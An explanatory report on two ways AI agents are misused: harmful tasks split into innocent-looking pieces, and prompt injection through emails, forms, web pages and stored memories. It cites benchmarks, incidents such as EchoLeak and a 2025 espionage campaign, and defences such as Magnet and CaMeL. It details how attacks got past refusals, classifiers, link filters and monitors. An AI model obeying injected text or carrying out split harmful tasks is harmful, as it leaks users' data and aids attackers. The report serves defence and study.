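An agent can carry out a task as well as explain it, so a task split across several instructions may end in an action that none of them described. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built DeCompBench to measure this. They wrote 101 templates for harmful tasks in eight categories, such as data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Each template is a graph that shows which steps depend on which. They used these templates to produce 253 tasks for an agent working in a simulated company with a real database, code repository and file store.

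GPT-4o split every task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. The agent received them one at a time, and the researchers cleared its conversation history after each, as if the requests had come from different accounts. Only the agent's changes to the company's systems carried over. A split task counted as refused if the agent refused any part of it. It counted as a success only if the result passed every check. Three quarters of the checks were fixed rules that didn't require another model's judgement.

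| Agent | Refused whole tasks | Refused split tasks | Completed whole tasks | Completed split tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed | 0% | Not tested | 0% | Not tested |

A filter on individual requests would probably have helped little. Three safety classifiers, shown one subtask at a time, rated about 97% of the subtasks harmless. Most of the split tasks that failed did so because the agent made a mistake. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of failures, depending on the agent. Better agents might therefore succeed more often, although GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

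The small Llama model failed every task without refusing any, so an attacker can't just download a weak model and give it the whole task. But the researchers did not test it on the split tasks, so its failure doesn't show that the pieces required a frontier model.

The six stronger agents completed 43% to 68% of the split tasks, but how much they add for an attacker should be judged against the 32% completed by Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that anyone can download and that uses only 3.3 billion parameters at a time. Qwen completed only 15.7% of the tasks when they were given whole, and fewer refusals explain only part of the improvement. It completed about 21% of the whole tasks it did not refuse. If it had done equally well on the ones it refused, its total would also have been about 21%, so most of the rise to 32% probably came from splitting making the tasks easier, not from hiding their purpose.

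### One prompt, one conversation, separate sessions

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) changed only how the pieces of a harmful task reached the model. An expert split two tasks, making a phishing kit (a fake login page and an email that lures people to it) and planning an incendiary device. Nine models received the pieces in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions, where a model saw earlier results only when its own piece required them. The study ran each combination of task, model and delivery method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

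A run counted as a success if the attacker obtained at least half the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% for a single prompt, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the requests became more separated. This fits the explanation that a model recognises a harmful task more easily when it sees the whole task. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that the halfway threshold is arbitrary, and a different one would give different rates.

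Splitting made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol produced no login page, phishing email or part of the device plan under any of the three conditions. Yet it was one of the six agents that completed 43% to 68% of the split tasks in DeCompBench. The two tests covered different harms and split the tasks differently, and Isak and Dressman tested all the models through GitHub Copilot, which may have added its own safeguards. A model that resists splitting in one test can fail another, so a developer can't rely on a single result.

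### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers have already used this method against real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

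The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that divided each intrusion into technical tasks for sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The scaffold tracked the whole attack and combined the results, so the sub-agents could do their tasks without being given the context of the attack. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

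The operators deceived the model both by splitting the task and by lying about who they were. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much each deception contributed. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

The attack became visible because it lasted so long. At its peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic then took ten days to map the full operation, banning accounts as it found them. This is one company's account of the misuse of its own product, and it covers only what happened on Claude, but it shows that a capable group found splitting the task worth the effort. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same method has since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. Publicly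 available software now provides much of the scaffold.

### A running list for each user

An attacker who sends a few requests a week would not stand out by volume, so a provider has to connect sessions in some other way. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detectors that examine one prompt at a time miss split attacks, and that defences that remember earlier requests were promising. Deciding what to remember is difficult, because a piece may look important only after the user has obtained the others.

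Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, records what each user has obtained and ignores the reasons the user gave, because anyone can write an innocent reason into a prompt but the model's output is harder to disguise. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. After every session, a language model checks the assistant's output for each component, and the detector permanently adds any that are present to the user's record. The detector flags the user when the record contains a chosen share of the components for any one attack.

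Suppose the experts list four components for phishing, and the provider flags anyone who has three of them:

| Session | Login form | Email template | Code that sends email | Hosting instructions | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4, flagged |

No session contains more than two components, so a detector that examined each session separately with the same threshold would flag none of them. The second login form doesn't matter, and a hundred unrelated sessions in between wouldn't either.

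Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 test cases. One judged each session separately. The other selected the 20 messages from a user's history that most resembled known attack components and judged them together. Precision is the share of flagged users who were attackers, recall is the share of attackers flagged, and F1 combines the two. Magnet's precision below is calculated from its recall and F1.

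| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. Magnet's lead over the 20-message detector is small, but duplicate sessions affect Magnet less. When the researchers added many copies of one attack session, the copies displaced other evidence from the 20 messages. With 25 copies, the 20-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%. Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73% regardless of the number of copies.

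### False alarms and unlisted attacks

Precision in a test depends on the proportion of attackers in it. If half of the 336 cases were attacks, Magnet's scores imply that it flagged about 3.6% of the harmless users. At that rate, among a million users of whom 100 were attackers, it would catch 75 attackers and flag about 36,000 harmless users. A provider could use these flags to choose accounts for a closer check, but if it banned flagged users automatically, almost everyone it banned would be harmless.

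The false-alarm rate could also be higher in practice. The harmless cases came from ordinary chatbot conversations and failed attacks, so probably few of them involved professional web developers. A hospital's IT department makes login forms, writes password-reset emails and automates sending them as part of its normal work. Because Magnet's list never shrinks, a busy department would probably be flagged eventually. The provider could let old entries expire, but that would also help a patient attacker.

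The experts' lists also limit what Magnet can find. The lists covered both attacks in the test, so the scores don't show how well Magnet would detect an attack that no one had broken down. Isak and Dressman compare this with antivirus software that recognises known signatures, which identifies familiar threats precisely but misses new ones. They suggest that software might eventually propose new lists.

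Monitors must also raise the alarm in time, because an alarm after the data has left is of little use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on simulated transcripts of agents at work. A correct alarm had to come between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal, a window that was typically ten messages long for split tasks. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript, the monitors that judged the agent's actions rated the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. But all the monitors were poor at raising the first alarm inside the window. High scores for sorting finished transcripts are therefore weak evidence that a monitor can stop an attack in progress.

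### More accounts than one

Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses one account, and acknowledge that spreading the work over several is a simple way around their detector. Brown and colleagues designed a monitor for this case. It groups similar conversations from all accounts as they arrive. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious activity, a language model reads the most relevant conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

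In simulated traffic, this monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor that examined each conversation alone. It added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The standard monitor had caught the distributed attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. However, the new monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The main tests had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a large provider surely has far more.

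Grouping requests by similarity also can't establish who receives the answers. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that a provider may see exactly the same requests whether one attacker collects all the answers or several strangers each keep one. They prove that if nothing else links the accounts and the attacker can keep trying, no monitor can reliably stop the attack without also blocking many innocent users. None of the ten defences they tested did so. More intelligent filters would not solve this, because the text of the requests doesn't reveal who collects the answers. Better evidence of identity or making new accounts costly would help, but either would make the service less private or less accessible. Even a perfect identity check at one company would not cover what the attacker requests from another.

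### When the pieces end up in one place

In most of these attacks, the user takes the pieces away and the provider never sees them assembled. *Magnet* contrasts this with attacks that leave the harm in something the defender owns, such as a company's code. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested the second kind on nine coding agents. The attacker can add tickets, which are short work orders that developers or their agents carry out. Each of the 199 test cases consists of three tickets that each look like routine work but together create a security flaw.

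The agents produced exploitable code in 53% to 86% of cases and refused only twice across all runs. When the researchers asked four of the agents for the flaw directly, between 0% and 20.4% of the results were vulnerable. The Claude models mostly refused, while OpenAI's models mostly wrote a safe version. The researchers had kept only cases whose tickets looked plausible, so these rates don't apply to tickets in general, though an attacker would select tickets in the same way.

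Steinberg and Gal report that letting agents remember all three tickets closes about half of the gap between split and direct requests, but their figures for individual agents suggest less. With full memory, GPT-5.3's success rate fell by 22.6 points, about a third of its gap, and GPT-5.4's fell by only 2 points. Most of the problem therefore remained even when the agent could see all three tickets, which it had been asked to complete rather than check for an attack.

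AI reviewers that received the combined code changes for an ordinary review approved 24.8% of the exploitable ones on average. Five reviewers told to act as security testers approved between 3.0% and 17.6%. With these instructions, a small open-weight model caught 88.4% of the flaws for about a tenth of a cent per review and raised false alarms on 4.6% of 608 real code changes. However, the test cases had been chosen to get past ordinary reviewers, so attackers who prepared for reviewers acting as security testers would probably do better.

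## Hidden instructions in what agents read

The attacker in MOSAIC-Bench could file tickets that the coding agents were supposed to carry out. Prompt injection requires less access, because the attacker only has to put text where someone else's agent will read it, for example by sending an email, filling in a form or publishing a web page. If the agent follows instructions in that text, it acts with its user's login and permissions, so its actions look like the user's own.

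### Why a model obeys a stranger's text

A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens. Before each step, the scaffold joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any tool outputs into that sequence, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers often mark where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model keeps the parts separate only as far as training has taught it to. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the problem to the trait that makes these models useful, because they follow instructions in ordinary language regardless of who wrote them.

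Willison, a programmer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that checks on the format of the input don't work for prompts, because natural language has no fixed format.

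Willison also complains that many developers ignore prompt injection because they confuse it with jailbreaking. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, while in a prompt injection it is an outsider. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against injection, because the hidden request is often one the model should normally accept, such as forwarding a document.

The agent is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. File permissions and login checks don't stop the agent, because it is allowed to open the files and its request comes from inside the boundary.

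### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It can read its user's email and any file the user is allowed to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot send out some of this data by emailing an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email along with internal documents, the data could leak without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, and the researchers named it EchoLeak.

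The email instructed Copilot to take the most sensitive details in its context, write them into the web address of an image and include that image in its answer. The program displaying the answer loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. The user saw at most what looked like a broken image. The attacker had also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer gave no hint of the cause.

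Microsoft had three protections in place that should have stopped this.

| Protection | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions in incoming text | The attacker worded the email as an ordinary business request to a person |
| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | The attacker used a second way of writing links, which the filter did not recognise |
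| A browser rule that blocks images from unapproved sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list fetched the image for the attacker |

Each protection looked for a particular sign of an attack, and the researchers found a version of the attack without that sign. None of the protections checked whether an outsider's email was about to cause internal data to leave the company. The file permissions worked correctly, since Copilot opened only what the employee could open.

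Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the details in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips such links and embedded images from incoming mail, and Microsoft reportedly also lets companies restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These repairs block the route the data took, but they don't train the model to identify the source of the instructions it processes.

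EchoLeak, a prompt injection that took data from an AI product in commercial use, was unusual mainly because the victim didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known prompt injection to take data from such a product, but that is doubtful, because Willison lists 14 products in which researchers had found ways to steal data this way since April 2023.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

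An agent is open to this kind of theft if it meets the three conditions Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Copilot met all three. So does the hospital technician's agent if it can open the technician's mail, read web pages and run searches. Even a search may be enough to send data out, because the agent can put the data in the query.

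The test applies to combinations of tools as well as single products. A user may install one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages, each harmless alone. Willison notes that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave, but no vendor can do this for a combination the user assembled. One tool can also supply all three parts. An agent connected to the code-hosting site GitHub could read a public bug report written by an attacker, open the user's private code and publish some of it in a proposed change.

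Even a large company can find it difficult to close every route by which data can leak. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that relied on a permission that seems safe. Microsoft let the Cowork agent email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening an email could send an attacker a link for downloading the user's files. SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers get data out through Bing, much as EchoLeak had through Teams. TechRadar reports that the security company Varonis found SearchLeak and that the attack required one click from the victim. Microsoft has since patched it.

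The trifecta tests only for data theft. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files or spend money is dangerous even if it can't send data out.

### Forms, browsers and memories in 2026

Researchers demonstrated all the attacks in this table.

| Reported in 2026 | Target | Attacker's way in | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Microsoft Copilot Studio | A SharePoint form | The agent emails customer data to the attacker |
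| April | Salesforce Agentforce | A public form for sales enquiries | The agent emails out sales records |
| July | Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension | The agent reads the user's mail, documents or calendar |
| July | OpenClaw and other personal agents | An email | The agent stores a false memory and acts on it later |
| July | Four of seven AI browsers tested | A web page | The agent reads the user's data on other websites |
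| August | Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas | Emails and posts on X | Account takeovers and unauthorised purchases |

According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Capsule Security found both of the April flaws. Businesses use Copilot Studio and Agentforce to build their own agents. Anyone could type instructions into the form, and the agent treated them as part of its orders. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, the official record of the Microsoft flaw, classifies it as command injection. The usual fix for command injection is to neutralise the special characters that mark a command, but instructions written in English don't need those characters.

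Microsoft patched Copilot Studio in January 2026, about seven weeks after Capsule reported the flaw. The news site Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully stop data from leaking. Salesforce fixed the specific case and made its agents ask a person by default before taking actions by email. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI incident database entry, describes the April flaws as "exploited in practice". But an AI system generated that text, and Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes only what attackers could have done and what researchers showed.

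In July, four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that the same flaw underlies all four, but the attack on Claude for Chrome didn't use hidden instructions. Anthropic's extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click was real, so another extension could fake it with six lines of code. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the other extension must already be able to run code on Anthropic's website, and that in the default mode the user still has to approve the task. This is also a confused deputy, but a programmer can fix it by checking the click, while nobody knows an equivalent check for a sentence in an email.

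Attacks on memory are harder to notice. Personal agents such as OpenClaw keep notes about their users from one session to the next, and some check the inbox on a schedule while the user is away. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether one email could make an agent store a false fact or preference, say nothing about it to the user, and act on it in a later session. All three happened in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write these emails by practising on a similar agent of their own, without seeing how the victim's agent reacted.

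*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims a colleague has a new address. The agent stores the claim, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. A person could fall for the same trick. A defence that only looks for commands would probably miss the email, because it contains none.

Agents in AI browsers can bypass an older security boundary. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading a user's data on another. The policy restricts the code on each page but not an agent working inside the browser, which can read data on both sites. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes tests by University of Washington researchers, who found that in four of seven AI browsers, a malicious page could use the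 agent to access data on other sites.

Zenity, an AI security company, gave the August demonstrations. Notebookcheck reports that a prepared email and an ordinary request to summarise the inbox were enough to make Claude in Chrome send out the victim's mail and share their entire Google Drive. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that Zenity had informed Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026, but the flaws remained unpatched.

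### What criminals have done

There is much less evidence about real attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) reports that researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint found attackers using the method against working AI systems. The attackers hide instructions in web pages, documents and emails to try to get agents to steal data or passwords or contact the attackers' servers.

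Freestone names no victim and does not say how many attempts succeeded. Security researchers found the individual flaws the article describes, such as one in an assistant for the monitoring software Grafana. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells the kind of data controls the article recommends. The report is good evidence that attackers are planting hidden instructions on live websites, but weak evidence of how often the instructions work.

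### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences, most of them against prompt injection and the rest against jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed set of known attacks or an automated attack not designed for that defence. When the team adapted the attack to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

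In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to write better texts. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

One defence marks the trusted text with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against these two in as few as 1% of cases, but the adaptive attack succeeded against both in more than 95%. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on examples of attacks. The adaptive attack raised the success rate against it from 2% to 96%. Circuit-breaking, which kept the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* from using a retrieved abstract, failed every time as a defence against jailbreaks.

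Detectors that screen the text separately did little better. The attack beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. MELON instead runs the agent a second time and asks it only to summarise what the tools returned in the first run. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the returned text probably caused it. The attack beat MELON in 76% of cases, and in 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

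Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how many resources it would take, so they gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, detailed feedback such as a detector's confidence score. Someone who emails a stranger's agent gets no such feedback, so the success rates overestimate how often ordinary criminals would succeed. But the people in the contest often had little feedback either, and for every task in a selected set, at least one of them succeeded, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The failure of old attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defence works.

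The AI companies differ in how much they test. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings and reported how the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 in one setting, against known attacks, and gave a single score. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### Rates for current models

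Anthropic's results show rapid improvement, though the tests differ. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which The Decoder reported. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's summary of Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with a model. The rest of the figures are from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded |
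|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strongest attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, the same with added safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% after 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8, a newer Gray Swan test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5, the same newer test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
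| Opus 5, browser | 0% in 129 scenarios |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting, but attacks usually succeeded in another, so a single attack success rate per model can be very misleading. The safeguards around the model also affect the rate. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that improved safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 in the browser from 8.0% to 1.4%.

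Zero in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If 2.3% of all comparable scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain none about 5% of the time. Real attackers also look for weak scenarios instead of sampling at random. Zenity's attacks on Claude in Chrome don't contradict the result, because Zenity reported them to Anthropic months before Opus 5 came out.

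PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, using attacks based on ones the company had found in real products. PromptArmor checked automatically whether the attacker had reached goals such as stealing data or installing ransomware. The table shows some of the results from late 2026.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin of error (points) |
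|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, both made large improvements between versions, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than the earlier Kimi K3, at 31.4%. The margins of error are too wide to rank GPT-6 Astra against the two Claude models.

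Opus 5 did much worse in PromptArmor's test than in Anthropic's browser test. PromptArmor used different tasks and newer attacks, and the browser figure applies to Anthropic's own software, which may include safeguards that PromptArmor's agents lacked. The two companies also have opposing commercial interests. Anthropic sells the model and benefits from a low attack success rate, while PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other tests. Another security vendor, Alice, got even higher rates. Cohen and Segal (2026) report in *ENT-IPI Bench* that each of eight leading models failed in most of the company's 147 scenarios.

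AISI, its American counterpart, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design Gray Swan's contest. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing, and that they succeeded at least once against every model.

### What a 1% success rate is worth

Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade", and even 99% may not be enough.

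Suppose a malicious email hijacks an agent 1% of the time. An attacker who sends one to each of 100,000 people who use such agents can expect 1,000 successes. The emails cost almost nothing, and a failed one may look like ordinary spam. The attacker also doesn't need an account with the AI provider, so the provider may have no account to close.

An attacker targeting one particular hospital has to send several emails to the same agent. If each email has an independent 1% chance of working, 69 emails give a 50% chance of at least one success, and 100 give 63%. But the attempts may not be independent. At the other extreme, 1% of agents obey every such email and the rest never do, so 100 emails to one agent still have only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who sends one email to each of 100,000 people expects 1,000 successes in either case, because the expected number depends only on the average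 success rate.

The measured rates for Opus 4.5 lie between these extremes. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. A persistent attacker gains less than that calculation predicts, apparently because some tasks resisted almost every attempt.

But an average rate counts every attempt, including the bad ones. An attacker can buy access to the same model, try out 500 emails in private and send only the five that worked. Those five should succeed much more than 1% of the time, though not every time, because the model's behaviour varies and the victim's agent has different settings. In Zhang and colleagues' attack on memory, such practice was effective enough that they needed only one email per victim.

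A low attack success rate still helps because the attacker has to do more work and the provider gets more failed attempts to learn from. It helps most when a successful attack does little damage. A 1% chance of success may be acceptable if the result is a bad meeting summary, but not if the agent sends out patient records.

### What a hijacked agent gives the attacker

These cases show that an agent's permissions limit what an attacker can gain. Freestone therefore recommends checking every data request outside the model, where hidden text can't influence the check. This keeps a hijacked agent away from files that its user isn't allowed to open. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to open the stolen files. To stop that attack, the check would also have to account for where the data was going and what the agent had read beforehand. Another approach is to design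 agents so that untrusted text never reaches the part that makes decisions.

Human approval, the default in Claude for Chrome and in Salesforce's email actions, would stop a forged task if the user noticed that they hadn't asked for it. It helps less when an agent checks the inbox at night, or when a false memory leads to an action the user did ask for.

The hijacked agents read files, sent emails, loaded images and stored notes, so removing dangerous knowledge from the weights would not have prevented these attacks. The attacks also gave no one a dangerous capability that a developer had tried to withhold, so they don't show that removing knowledge or restricting a model's release fails to keep those capabilities from people.

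An attacker could in principle use prompt injection to exploit a restricted capability through someone else's account. Suppose the hospital's security team has a verified account for a model with looser cybersecurity filters, and its agent reads bug reports from strangers. An attacker could hide text in a report instructing the agent to look for flaws in another company's product and send back what it finds. The provider would see a request from a vetted customer and apply the looser filters. The attacker would still need a way to get the results out of the hospital's systems, and the model would have to carry out a task unrelated to the report.

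## An agent design that keeps untrusted text away from decisions

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on a model to recognise an attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design which instead assumes that any model that reads untrusted text may follow instructions in it. Such a model can still extract information from the text, but it cannot choose which tools the agent uses. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a tag on a piece of data, closer to Hardy's ticket than to something an AI model can do.

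### Two models and an interpreter

The user's request goes to a privileged model, which writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program specifies which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. The privileged model receives the request and a description of each tool, but never the tools' output. For example, it can write code to fetch an email, but it doesn't receive the email's text.

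If the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as an address, it calls a second, quarantined model, which reads the text and returns a value in the form the program specifies. The quarantined model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the text can make it return the wrong address but can't make it send anything.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches a label to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The interpreter also tracks which values each new value depends on, so an address taken from a stranger's email remains untrusted no matter how many steps later the program uses it.

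Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that the developer or user wrote for that tool. The policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. For example, it might block an email that would send a private file to anyone who isn't permitted to read it. The interpreter thus acts as a reference monitor that checks where data came from and where it is going, which none of Copilot's protections did in EchoLeak.

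### One request, with honest and tampered notes

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from the original paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Suppose the document is a budget that only the user and Bob may read, and an attacker may have edited the notes.

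| Step in the program | Honest notes | Tampered notes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | Notes, labelled untrusted | Notes, labelled untrusted |
| Quarantined model extracts the document's name | "Budget" | "Budget" |
| Quarantined model extracts the address | Bob's address, untrusted | Attacker's address, untrusted |
| Fetch the document | Budget, for the user and Bob only | Budget, for the user and Bob only |
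| Check the policy and send | Bob may read it, so the agent sends it | The attacker may not, so the agent stops or asks the user |

The program is the same in both cases, so separating the two models would not be enough. The agent would carry out the five planned steps and send the budget to the attacker. Willison proposed such a separation in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues added the labels and policies to fix this flaw.

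The policy can also interrupt an honest request. If Bob has a new address that isn't on the list, the agent has to ask the user, just as it does with the attacker's address. But if the tampered notes name a different document that Bob is also allowed to read, the agent sends him the wrong document without asking.

### What the design guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow paths the planner laid out using trusted information. The policies also guarantee that no call breaks the rules for that tool.

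The guarantee holds only if the tools supply correct labels, the interpreter tracks every dependency, and the policies match what the user wants. The design also trusts the user's request, so if a user pastes a stranger's email into it, the stranger's text can influence the agent's decisions. For the same reason, the design does not stop a malicious user.

A hidden instruction can still make the quarantined model write a false summary or falsely report that a condition is met, which may send the program down a different branch. The design is weakest when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports this weakness in a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch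 ran. With the policies turned off, an attacker who controlled the file could use any of the tools.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich", changes it to "not rich" if the user's bank balance is low, and emails an outsider if the marker is still "rich". When the balance is high, the line that changes the marker never runs, so the interpreter doesn't label the marker as secret. The email then reveals that the balance is high. An outsider can't normally get the privileged model to write such a program, because that model doesn't read the outsider's text. But if that model is itself at fault, the policies might fail to contain it. In a simpler error that may matter more in practice, the interpreter treated text as trusted even after a program had inserted an untrusted value into it.

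### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing about as many tasks as an undefended agent.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks and got a less favourable result. The table shows their results with GPT-5.2, including for their own agent, Randori.

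| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, policies on | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

The completion rates are uncertain by about 20 points or more in either direction because there were only 16 different tasks. But CaMeL's completion rate fell by a similar amount with another model. Garby and colleagues also cite a test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks in which CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21.

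The benchmark probably understates the value of the policies, which seem to have large drawbacks and prevent very little here. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that no sensible program for that task would call, so separating the two models was enough to stop it. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would instead try to change a value that the program already uses, like the address in the meeting notes.

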